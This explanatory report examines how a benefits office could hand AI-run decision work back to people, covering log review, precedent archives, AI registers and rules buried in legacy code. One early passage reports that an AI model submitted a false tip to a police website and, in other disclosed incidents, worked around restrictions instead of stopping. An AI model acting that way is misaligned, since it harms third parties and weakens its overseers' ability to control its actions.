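Without scanned documents, the files would total about 55 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary phone. But reading every transcript would take 208 people working eight hours a day, slightly more than the 200 examiners who could decide the claims themselves. In a hand-back, the examiners could read the decision records for all the open claims in a morning, while the transcripts would take them about eight weeks.

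Even a well-equipped company can fail to notice what its systems have done. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

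Anthropic later worked out what the model had done, so it presumably had a record all along. People can use a log to explain an error afterwards, but if nobody reads it for two months, the error can keep spreading. In the benefits office, an error that went unnoticed for that long could affect more than 40,000 claims. M-25-21 requires periodic human review where feasible, and the AI Act requires deployers to monitor their systems, but neither sets a minimum for how much people must read.

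Software can do some of the checking by flagging records that don't match the logs. On the figures above, two people could read every decision record on the day the agents wrote it, and four more could read 20 full transcripts a day. Those six would know the office's current claims better than anyone else there, and if the work were handed back to people, they could start training the other 194 examiners on the first day.

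## Can past decisions teach new staff how to decide?

Reviewers who had read the agents' claims every day could start training other examiners, but they would need examples. Old decisions are the obvious source, because they show trainees how the office applied a vague rule to real people. These decisions are most useful when an experienced official has picked out a few and explained why they matter. A raw archive of several hundred thousand decisions is much harder to learn from, especially if an AI wrote them.

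### What agencies have to publish

The U.S. Code's *Public Information; Agency Rules, Opinions, Orders, Records, and Proceedings*, part of the Freedom of Information Act, requires each federal agency to post online its final opinions and orders, its policy statements, and staff manuals and instructions that affect the public. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) points out that an agency generally can't use a decision as precedent against a private party unless it has indexed and posted the decision.

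The benefits office could break this rule by accident if the reviewers put 300 instructive refusals in a private folder and examiners then refused new claims because they resembled the old ones. Claimants could object that the office was relying on secret precedents. Turning the lesson into an instruction to staff, such as "discount an examination more than 12 months old", would be safer. The office would probably have to publish that instruction, and claimants would then know to get a new examination before applying.

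The act plainly covers formal decisions on appeal, but it may not cover first refusals, which claimants can still contest. Most of the office's 250,000 decisions a year might therefore never reach a public archive.

### Precedents, archives and manuals

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges and publishes a small selection as precedents. Immigration judges must follow a precedent unless the facts of their case differ in a way that matters or the government has overruled it. The board published 70 decisions in 2025, the most since 2009, according to OPB's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026). EOIR's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026) lists 35,362 completed appeals for the 2025 fiscal year, so roughly one appeal in 500 produced a precedent. The board never makes the vast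 majority of its other decisions public.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* lists 186 precedents up to 6 November 2026. Judging by their page numbers, they fill about 1,100 pages, which a new judge could read in a week or two.

But the selection is lopsided. The Attorney General picked 68 of the 186 for publication, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls this influence over the board unprecedented. The ten most recent of those 68 all went against the immigrant. In seven of them, the board held that an immigration judge was wrong to rule for the immigrant. A new judge could learn from these ten when the board thinks a judge has been too lenient, but not when it thinks a judge has been too strict.

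The Board of Veterans' Appeals publishes far more decisions, having issued over 92,000 in the 2025 fiscal year by late July (Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025)). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rule 1303. Nonprecedential nature of Board decisions*, each decision is binding only in the case it decides, although judges may consider earlier decisions that reasonably relate to the case before them. A trainee can find a decision in the archive on almost any injury, but nothing marks which of two conflicting decisions to follow.

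The veterans' board also does not have to follow the department's manuals, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *38 CFR 19.5* (2016). So an examiner who learned only from its decisions might miss instructions that first-level staff apply every day. The U.S. Senate's *Veterans Appeals Efficiency Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced that June, would order a study of which questions would benefit from precedents and an independent assessment of whether the board could issue them.

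The Social Security Administration relies more on published rulings, which its adjudicators must follow, and on a public operations manual. A manual entry is much quicker to learn than a line of cases because an official has already worked out the general rule. But much is lost when cases are reduced to a rule. "Consider whether recent work suggests that the claimant can keep a job" is easy to remember, but it doesn't settle whether two weeks in a cousin's shop counts as such work.

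ACUS's advice on precedent leaves the same gap. ACUS suggests reserving precedential status for decisions that settle a new question, clear up confusion or change an earlier holding, and it counts routine application of settled policy to the facts of one case as a reason against that status. That is sensible for a body of law, but the warehouse worker's claim would never qualify, and a new examiner will face dozens like it. ACUS also suggests labelling useful non-binding decisions "informative" or "notable", which suits such claims much better.

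### Whether shared decisions make people consistent

People who work from the same law and past decisions still decide differently. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* discusses a study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag that found disparities in asylum decisions serious enough to undermine their fairness. The study covered four levels of decision-making, including immigration judges and the board above them.

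Veterans' benefits show a similar spread. In 2005 GAO found that average disability compensation ranged from $6,710 per veteran in Ohio to $10,851 in New Mexico (Hennings 2026, *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*). Hennings, a former judge on the veterans' board who now works for a law firm that represents veterans, accepts that some of the gap reflects differences in veterans and their claims, but says the variation has long been larger than those factors can explain.

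Nobody knows how consistent the board's own judges are. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* recommended that the board study this, but the board disagreed, saying that variation is inherent in deciding individual cases. The board is partly right, but a trainee needs to tell legitimate variation from error and can't do that by reading the archive.

Quality review ought to help by sorting good decisions from bad. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys at the board reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any legal error. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases from the period and concluded that the board's advertised accuracy rate of 94 percent was inaccurate. David Ames, a co-author, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

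Later figures are also mixed. In the 2024 fiscal year the board's reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, or about one in every 23. Yet between 2020 and 2022 the court above the board sent back about 80 percent of the decisions it reviewed because their reasoning was inadequate. Claimants appeal only 8 or 9 percent of decisions, presumably the weaker ones, so the true rate of poor reasoning must lie between the reviewers' rate and the court's. Hennings adds that when a decision is sent back, the board often reaches the same result with better reasons. An archived decision can therefore teach a trainee poor reasoning even when its outcome is sound.

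Social Security has struggled with consistency too, despite its rulings and manual. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2013) proposed ways to make Social Security's disability decisions more consistent, including changes to how adjudicators evaluate medical opinions. The benefits office's agents also had to evaluate medical opinions when the warehouse worker's two doctors disagreed.

### How newcomers use the material

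DAV (2025), an organisation for disabled veterans, told Congress that the veterans' board had 1,060 attorneys supporting 132 judges, and that many of the attorneys were still in training. DAV thought that hiring people experienced in veterans' law would shorten the training. So even qualified lawyers with a huge archive need training before they are fully productive, and they have about one judge to learn from for every eight attorneys. In the benefits office, six reviewers would have to train 194 examiners, or about 32 each.

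The training programme for veterans' claims staff has to prepare new employees and keep experienced ones up to date with constantly changing policies (VA OIG (2024)). Immigration courts especially need good teaching cases now, because they have focused on hiring temporary judges from a wider pool of applicants (Congressional Research Service (2026)).

How trainees read a case matters as much as which case they read. Those who see the decision first will usually find it reasonable, so a better exercise is to give them the file without the result, have them decide, and then compare. Archives of decisions rarely allow this, because they hold the opinions but not the medical reports behind them. Examiners can learn some things only from live claims, but those who have already decided 200 old ones will make fewer mistakes that affect real people.

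### When agents have written the archive

At 250,000 decisions a year, the office's agents would match an archive of 500,000 human decisions in two years. A trainee could learn faster from the agents' decisions than from the human ones, because a single model may apply much the same pattern to every claim, while 200 examiners each have their own habits. The disparities among veterans' offices suggest that human archives are inconsistent enough for this to matter.

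The drawback is that the pattern is the model's own and includes habits such as counting a few days' work against claimants. An office that used the agents' decisions to train its next model would pass those habits on, with more examples of them each time. Every archived decision should therefore have a label showing whether an agent or a person made it, and whether a person checked it. Trainees could then read the human decisions separately.

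Appeals also distort the archive. Immigration judges almost always give their decisions orally, and the court transcribes one only if somebody appeals, according to the judges' association, NAIJ. Cases that nobody contested have no written reasons to study. When the board agrees with the judge, it may add nothing useful. Department of Justice (2019) describes a standard order that affirms a decision in two fixed sentences, without explanation.

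Even the appeals that produce full opinions are unusual. By the Justice Department's count, the board upheld only 123 of 55,065 ordinary case appeals on the merits in the two years to September 2025. Former Appellate Immigration Judges (2026) argue that the department has dramatically undercounted. But if the figure is roughly right, a trainee who read mostly published reversals would greatly overestimate how often judges get things wrong.

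There may also be fewer opinions in future. EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule issued in February, provided for the board to dismiss appeals summarily unless a majority of its members voted to hear them. The Center for Immigration Studies' *CIS Comments on the Immigration Courts’ Appellate Efficiency Rule* supports this as a way to concentrate on the backlog and on novel or complex cases. Summary dismissal is a reasonable use of scarce judges, but it would leave even fewer reasoned decisions on ordinary cases.

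Decisions that people wrote before the agents arrived can guide new staff only for a while, because both the law and the facts change. The 39 newest immigration precedents overruled six older ones, the earliest from 1945. In *A-E-V-M-*, the board held that President Maduro's removal changed conditions in Venezuela, so a judge must now reassess the danger that an asylum seeker from there would face. An older decision on a similar claim could mislead new staff even if it is correct on the law.

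Privacy limits what an office can publish, since a back injury, a small town and a cousin's shop may be enough to identify someone. Removing those details might also remove the fact that decided the claim. But an office preparing to hand work back to people can keep the full files in a restricted internal collection and publish only the instructions it draws from them.

### Choosing 300 claims

Suppose the office wants to teach its new examiners to decide borderline claims, which make up about 5 percent of all claims. Each examiner has time to study 300 claims (both figures are invented). How much they learn about borderline claims depends heavily on where those 300 come from.

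| Source of the 300 claims | Borderline claims | What trainees would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the past year | About 15 | Most kinds of close case |
| Appeal decisions | Probably many, all of them contested refusals | Close approvals, and close refusals that nobody appealed |
| Search for disagreement | About 250 | Claims on which every model makes the same mistake |

To find disagreement, the office would draw 5,000 claims at random from the year's 250,000, including approvals. About 250 should be borderline. The agents would decide each claim ten times, and a model from another company would decide it too. The office would keep any claim on which the agents' answers differed or the other model disagreed with them.

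It needs the other model because the agents can reach a weak decision consistently. They refused the warehouse worker's claim in 28 of 30 runs, so ten runs would usually produce nine or ten refusals. The claim would then look settled, and only an outside opinion would show that it was close.

If the search turned up 300 claims, three experienced officials would each decide all of them without seeing the agents' answers, which would take each official 100 hours at 20 minutes a claim. They might discard 50 as plain errors by one of the models, leaving 250 close calls. Where the officials disagreed with the agents, a manager would have to choose the office's policy and write it down. This choice is the most valuable step because without it the examiners would learn the agents' policy by default.

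The officials then sort the claims by the issue that made them difficult, such as an old examination or a short spell of work. Ten issues would have 25 claims each, 20 for practice and five for a final test. For some claims, the officials should add a second version with one fact changed, so that trainees can see which facts change the decision. The office also mixes in 50 routine claims, because people who study only close cases start to see routine ones as difficult. Each trainee would spend another 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, on the full set.

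GAO proposed something similar for people more than 20 years ago. Its *Veterans' Benefits* recommended regularly measuring consistency on medical conditions that call for difficult judgement. Another idea was to collect cases in which a reviewer recorded no error but would have decided differently, and to use them to identify training needs. In 2006 the veterans' board declined to act on a related recommendation because the department's claims administration had not shown that it was collecting such cases. An office without working agents, or with agents it distrusts, could still build its training set this way, but people would have to read claims twice to find the disagreements.

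### What AI could add

AI could make these archives much more useful. ACUS advises agencies to publish topical indexes and short summaries, to flag overruled decisions, and to track what later happened to each precedent if they have the resources. Few agencies could have paid people to do this for every routine decision, but an AI system could do it for 250,000 claims at a modest cost. When a rule changed, the system could mark every old decision that relied on the previous version. The veterans' bill expressly allows the board to use AI to look for questions on which precedent would help. Claims staff in the same department already use software that finds and summarises the evidence in a veteran's file (Government Executive (2025)).

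An index of past decisions is only as reliable as the reasons used to sort them. If a system sorted the agents' refusals by their stated grounds, it would file the warehouse worker's claim under "old examination", where a trainee interested in part-time work would not find it. Summaries carry a similar risk because the summariser has to guess which facts matter, and the shop work looks trivial until someone tests whether it affected the decision. The office could instead sort claims by the results of changed-fact tests, but it would have to run the tests on every claim.

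People would also have to check the index against the original files. If they checked 100 random entries and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 3 percent. In an archive of 250,000 claims, that would still allow up to 7,500 wrong entries. That many errors would be tolerable in a search tool, since an examiner who opens the file will usually notice the mistake. But for the 300 claims that every newcomer studies, somebody should read each file in full.

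## Could staff restart the work from a public AI register?

To study an office's old decisions, examiners first need to know which systems made them. Many governments publish an AI register, which lists the AI systems they use with a short description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI had counted 69 active registers worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Staff taking over the work could use a register to find a system and the office responsible for it, but they could not use it to decide claims.

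### The federal inventory

The American register is the federal AI use case inventory. An executive order created it in December 2020, and Congress required it in the Advancing American AI Act two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must report its uses of AI each year, including those still in development. National security systems and most basic research are exempt. Agencies may withhold details from the public where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment.

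The 2025 edition, as updated in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, of which 445 are high-impact. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec reports growth of 105 percent since 2024, based on an early 2024 count of 1,757, but the later 2024 file has 2,133 entries, which makes the growth 69 percent. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA told FedScoop that its count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The total is also a poor guide to how much work AI is doing, since nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known stage are still pilots or in development (Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)).

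Each entry is an agency's answers to a form. The form has 23 general questions, on topics such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and its training data. For high-impact systems in full use, agencies answer nine more questions about testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals. Seven of the nine are multiple choice, so the answers mostly show whether an agency has done the risk work that M-25-21 requires, not what it found.

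### Finding the systems

The dispute over Anthropic shows how a register can help when agencies have to stop using an AI system. Agencies had to publish their 2025 inventories by 28 January 2026, a month before President Trump told them to stop using the company's AI. GovExec counted 25 uses of Claude in the combined inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. An official planning the switch away from Claude could have started from those entries, which give the purpose and the responsible office.

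However, the list would have been incomplete because agencies report most everyday uses of commercial AI in a separate file, where they only indicate which of 20 common tasks they use it for. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot there. Agencies were not asked in that file what data they used it on or who oversaw it.

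Das and colleagues also traced individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, and their results suggest that a successor should read all three. The form grew from 10 fields to 62 and then shrank to 36. OMB dropped two questions that would have been important in a hand-back. One asked whether the system's documentation was available for review, and only 17.2 percent of entries in 2024 reported that it was complete. The other asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

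Some answers also disappeared between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and social history. In 2025 it left the question blank, although nothing indicates that the system had changed. The department's 2024 entry for another system, Nediser, was unusually helpful. It compared Nediser to a radiology resident whose draft reports are reviewed by a senior radiologist, so anyone planning to do without the system would know which profession to hire from. In the 2025 entry, the department promised only a "human in the loop".

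The 2024 file has no identification numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack them, partly because OMB lets agencies remove them from the public version. Das and colleagues therefore had to match systems by name and description, and linked 1,332 between the two years.

### European registers

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Das and colleagues review research which found that Dutch organisations disclosed information selectively and differed widely in how they managed their registers. Another study in their review found problems, including wrongful benefit denials, that a register entry had not revealed.

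Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The requirement rests on policy, not statute, and no regulator approves the entries, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Departments provide a short public summary and a second tier of information on how the system operates and whom it affects. The second tier would be more useful to new staff.

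The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The high-risk rules have been delayed, so the database may hold few systems for public benefits before December 2027.

In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Most registers ask for a basic description, but few ask about risks, appeals, outside evaluation or the legal basis for using the system. Staff taking over the work would miss the legal basis most, because they need it to know which rules the office is free to change. Longer forms did not solve the problem, since agencies often left the extra fields empty. Das and Guha also cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation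 and Development in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government but only three had a mandatory list of uses.

### How accurate the entries are

When GAO audited the federal inventory in 2023, it found that only five of 20 agencies had provided complete information, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. Agencies gave the stage of development as "unknown" for 346 of 1,241 uses, by GAO's count, so readers could not tell whether the AI was running for more than a quarter of the list. Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, among other things (Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*).

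Brookings found that over 85 percent of the high-impact entries for systems in full use in 2025 lacked some required information about risk, although high-impact entries should be the best in the inventory. A single department can distort such figures. Of the 102 high-impact entries with no answer to the question on potential impacts, 94 came from Veterans Affairs. The department later completed the answers for most of its systems and moved the rest into categories that no longer required them. The combined file does not show which blanks an agency was still working on.

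### The tax agency's missing staff

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers the best evidence of what happens to a register when the people responsible for it leave. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the agency's internal inventory, which listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The agency could have published 61 of these, but only 25 appeared in the Treasury's public inventory the following January.

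Employees who worked on AI left at short notice in the first half of 2025. GAO warned that, as a result, the remaining staff "could have a harder time" understanding whether individual projects were active, paused or cancelled, but it did not count any projects whose status nobody knew. Staff could not have relied on the inventory to find out, because nearly 10 percent of its entries did not give the project's status or its stage of development.

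The team that maintained the inventory also lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and stopped its quality reviews in early 2025. It began accepting entries that contained little more than a name, some contacts and a business unit. GAO found 62 entries with at least one flaw. The chief technology officer's AI team had lost half its staff and paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 projects. The inventory listed 14 projects across the agency as temporarily paused, a number GAO thought might be too low.

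Some systems were missing altogether. The IRS left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the responsible officials did not know the company was using any. The criminal investigators had also omitted several of their AI tools. A project to detect insider threats began in November 2022 but was missing from the inventory until June 2025.

The loss of knowledge had already caused trouble in contracting. The Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency repeatedly asked officials to justify individual contracts. Officials struggled to answer some of the questions because the procurement staff who best knew the technical details had gone. The agency had thousands of contracting documents, but finding an answer in them was evidently much harder than asking the person who had handled the contract.

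GAO was concerned with whether the IRS could keep using AI, not whether it could stop, but the two questions are connected. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include thorough quality checks on the inventory.

### One entry against the six needs

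Hurricane Score (entry DHS-2408 in the 2025 inventory) is a scoring system that the Department of Homeland Security used in managing people's cases. The department acknowledged in the entry that an inaccurate score might lead to "stricter or more lenient" requirements for someone. The table compares what a successor needs with the closest questions on the form, and includes the department's answers where Das and colleagues report them.

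| Need | Nearest questions | What a successor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and authority | Outputs; demographic variables | The score is "one of many factors". The form does not ask for the other factors, their weight or the legal authority. |
| Open cases | None | Nothing |
| Reasons | Potential impacts | The score can produce false positives. The form does not ask why anyone received a particular score. |
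| Procedures | Fail-safe; appeals | The law rules out an appeal. The fail-safe question is multiple choice, so it can't describe what staff should do. |
| Data | Training data; personal information | What kind of data the model learned from, but not where the case files are |
| Know-how | Operator training | Whether staff learn to use the score, but not whether they can work without it |

Even a perfectly completed entry would be little more help, because the form describes the system without explaining how to handle individual cases. Only the row on rules comes close to being useful, and staff would need the older edition to interpret it. In 2024 the department listed country of origin among the system's demographic variables, but it dropped it in 2025 without explanation. Staff reviewing a case from 2024 would want to know whether the model had stopped using country of origin or only the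 description had changed.

The department retired Hurricane Score in July 2026. If the score really was one factor among many, officers could probably manage without it far more easily than the benefits office could manage without its agents. But the inventory is unlikely to show how they managed. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use once more, then lets them drop it, and doesn't ask who does the work afterwards. About 9 percent of the 2025 entries, or some 325, were retired uses. Many of those were probably projects that never went into service, but asking who now does the work of the others would be a simple way to learn what happens when work is handed back to people.

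### Asking about the human procedure

For work that AI is still doing, OMB could also ask agencies where they keep the procedure for doing it without the AI, and when staff last used that procedure on real cases. Agencies already promise to switch systems off. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) sets out a "hard stop" policy under which the National Archives would immediately halt any AI that broke the risk rules, but it does not name anyone to take over the work. That omission matters little at the National Archives, which reported no high-impact AI at the time, but it would matter a great deal in the benefits office.

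Filling in the field would take little work. At one day for each of the 445 high-impact entries, the whole government would need less than two person-years. Practicing the work itself would take more time. If 20 benefits office employees decided claims by hand for one week a year, at five claims a day each, they would spend 100 working days on 500 claims, which the agents decide in about half a day. The exercise would also show whether the office still had 20 people able to do this.

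The stronger objection is that agencies would fill the field with stock phrases. When agencies had to justify treating systems presumed high-impact as not high-impact, the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. Many agencies would likewise describe their manual procedure by writing only that staff would "revert to manual processing." OMB should therefore ask for the date of the exercise, the number of cases staff decided and the location of the written procedure. An auditor could check those answers by requesting the case files. A manager could still choose 500 easy claims for the exercise, so the office should draw the claims at random.

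Tying the question to the high-impact label would give agencies another reason to avoid the label. Das and colleagues matched 272 systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and 44 of them were outside the high-impact category a year later. It would be better to bring back the old question about whether the AI can act without direct human involvement, and require every agency that answers yes to describe the human procedure in detail. More than 60 percent answered no in 2024, so the extra work would fall on a minority.

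Publishing the answers could show a vendor that an agency has never done the work without its product, and the vendor could then charge more when the contract is renewed. Agencies already report some uses to OMB that they withhold from the public, and they could do the same with these dates where disclosure would weaken the government's bargaining position. OMB would then still know which functions have no working human alternative.

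## What happens when the rules exist only in software?

An agency can write a manual procedure only if somebody there knows which rules its software applies. Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, could not list those rules for its largest payment, the age pension. The pension went to 2.67 million people in June 2025 and cost A$62.2 billion that financial year, or 8.4 percent of the federal budget. The Income Security Integrated System (ISIS), a mainframe system more than 40 years old, applies the means test and calculates each person's fortnightly rate.

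The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (27 January 2026) reports that in November 2024 the agency told the auditor that "there is no available documentation that lists the business rules for age pension" within ISIS. A business rule is a single instruction that applies law or policy to a case, such as an income limit. The only complete statement of these rules was the source code, which programmers had written over four decades.

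Staff had the Social Security Act, a public policy guide and internal operating instructions, and a well-trained person could probably calculate many pensions from those. But these documents describe what ISIS should do, and staff had no list of what it actually does, so they couldn't easily compare the two.

They were also poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. An internal review in January 2025 found that the agency trained staff to trust the system's calculations and gave them little training in doing the sums by hand. The agency had no process for independently recalculating the pensions ISIS produced.

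One error lasted about 12 years. In June 2010 the agency began moving some people automatically from other benefits to the age pension, and ISIS probably started ignoring some of their superannuation (retirement savings) at the same time. A case came to light in May 2019, and the agency thought it had solved the problem that December. More cases followed in 2021 and 2022 before a second fix worked. The error affected 175,032 pensioners, and the agency waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million. The agency had never found the error in its regular reviews of sample cases.

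The internal review blamed too little regression testing, the practice of rerunning old cases after a change to check that it hasn't affected anything else. A written rule might also have helped, because a tester who had read "count superannuation when someone transfers from another benefit" would have known to test such a case.

ISIS is usually right. The government estimates that about 97 percent of age pension money is paid accurately, and the Australian National Audit Office found that the biggest risks came from assets and investment income that people had not declared, or that they or the agency had got wrong. Missing documentation is a much bigger problem for anyone who has to replace the system or do its work.

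The auditor recommended that Services Australia document the rules for assessing age pension claims, and that it check and report on the rates its automation produces. The agency agreed to "work to ensure that business rules are appropriately documented", but gave no date in its published response. The rules have built up over 40 years, according to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules in core ISIS*. The agency's record on a related promise is not encouraging. It had agreed to finish assessing the risks of its older automations by the end of 2024, but in May 2025 it was late and could not give the auditor a new date.

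### How a rule gets lost

Rules gradually come to exist only in software. Programmers first translate a law into code, usually from a written specification. When the legislature changes the law, they add a line because that is less work than rewriting the program. They also add exceptions for court rulings, for people whom a new law exempts from its changes, and for faults in other systems. The specification falls behind the code, and the people who wrote them retire. After that, anyone who wants to know the policy has to ask a programmer what the code does.

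This invented fragment comes from a benefits office's income test:

```
10  income = wages - 90
20  IF region = 7 THEN income = income - 25
30  IF first_claim < 1998-07-01 THEN limit = 1460 ELSE limit = 1400
40  income = ROUND_DOWN(income)
50  IF income > limit THEN refuse
```

Lines 10 and 50 date from 1985, when the original statute exempted $90 of monthly wages and set an income limit. Line 30 is from 1998, when the legislature lowered the limit to $1,400 but let existing claimants keep the old one. The rounding in line 40 was a programmer's choice.

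A programmer added line 20 in 2003 because the regional office for region 7 was reporting wages $25 too high. The line subtracts the difference. The office corrected its figures in 2006, but nobody removed the line. Since then, a new claimant who earns $1,510 a month has passed the test in region 7, where the calculated income is $1,395, and failed it everywhere else, where it is $1,420. Once the programmer retires, line 20 will look as official as line 30 to anyone reading the code.

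In an earlier audit, in 2020, the Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia's documentation of its own system had gaps going back to the 1980s. The agency had documented changes since 2005, but it lost some of those records when it switched word processing software. It filed the documents by software release rather than by function, so anyone looking for the rule on rental income, for example, would have had to search every release that might have affected it.

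The agency also tried to write complete specifications for parts of ISIS, but the cost kept it from doing so consistently. It relied instead on staff who knew the system. The auditor considered this only a partial safeguard, because those staff might leave and might not understand the whole system.

Because the agency planned to replace ISIS and retire it by mid-2022, it did not think it worthwhile to fill old gaps in the system's documentation. That decision was defensible in 2020, but ISIS is still running. In September 2024 the agency rated its work on closing knowledge and documentation gaps as 25 percent complete.

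The scale explains some of the reluctance. GovTech Review's *Policy morass, legacy haunt $1bn DHS project* reported that ISIS had 30 million lines of code, with more than 350 components added since 1983. Parliament has amended the Social Security Act hundreds of times since 1991. iTnews' *Centrelink to replace crucial mainframe welfare calculator* reported that the rules are also spread across several mainframe applications, so nobody could find them all by reading one program.

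Some rules are never written into the code, so a team that recovered every rule in it would still miss them. When programmers can't change a system to fit a new requirement, staff use a workaround, such as calculating one figure by hand and typing in the result. The 2020 audit found that the agency did not track these workarounds.

### Colorado's 900 rules

In Colorado, the problems began when programmers first translated the law into code. The Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, went live in September 2004. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it had made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) emphasises that the rules had never gone through notice and comment, the process in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers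 the public's objections.

One rule ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which Colorado law did not allow. A third required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

Colorado's programmers could at least find and correct individual rules, because they kept the rules in decision tables, separate from the rest of the software. They listed each correction in release notes. Readable rules make errors easier to fix, but someone still has to fix them. The rule on cancer patients remained in place for about two years after newspapers reported it.

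In the meantime, staff entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right result, and officials published almost 6,000 pages of workarounds. As a result, some case files contain false information about claimants, and an examiner who reopened a claim years later could easily treat an invented income as real.

The system is still in use and remains awkward. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), county workers could need 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, and had to copy data between them by hand. *Reform the CBMS* (2025) says some people wrongly lost Medicaid after the pandemic because the system's programming failed to recognise that they had sent in their documents.

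Legislation published by the Colorado General Assembly calls for a redesign that replaces the existing technology with modules built on open standards and keeps the state in control of the system's direction. That should let Colorado replace one part without rebuilding the others. But open standards do not by themselves put eligibility rules into plain language, so the state would also have to ask its suppliers to do that.

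### Arkansas and Michigan

Until 2016, Arkansas had nurses who knew how to decide how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient needed. They visited each recipient and went through a survey of 286 questions. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm that sorted recipients into categories. Calo and Citron report that it recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. Kevin De Liban's clients in a federal lawsuit had lost an average of 43 percent of their care.

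Officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. In court, De Liban had the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, check one woman's case by hand, and Fries found that the system had made a mistake. Fries thought there were probably other mistakes, but could not offer a systematic way to find them. A federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

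De Liban had already worked out much of what the officials could not explain by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help. This shows that an outsider with code, a manual and real cases can recover rules that an agency has lost, which is encouraging for a hand-back. But the algorithm filled only 17 pages, and ISIS, at 50 lines a page, is about 35,000 times as long.

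Michigan's unemployment system shows how much harm one rule can do. The system averaged a person's quarterly earnings over every week of the quarter. If someone had truthfully reported no income for a week, the average made the report look false, and the system treated this as fraud. In two years it accused at least 34,000 people. Officials had expected automation to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the agency's staff. After people sued, the agency had to re-examine the fraud findings, and it reversed 64 percent of those it reviewed.

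The system's accusations did not include reasons, so a new investigator could not have learned the averaging rule from them. The rule would probably take only a few lines in the code.

### Old federal systems

The US government also has a lot of old code. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies 11 federal systems that are among the most critical and most in need of modernisation. Eight of them use outdated programming languages, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes GAO's warning that fewer and fewer people can support the two Treasury systems on the list, which run on COBOL and assembly code.

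Lost rules are easier to read in COBOL than in assembly code. COBOL dates from around 1960, and its designers wanted it to resemble English. A programmer could write line 20's subtraction as "SUBTRACT 25 FROM INCOME", which a benefits examiner could follow. Assembly code spells out the separate operations of a particular type of machine, so the same subtraction might take several cryptic instructions, which an examiner would need a specialist to translate.

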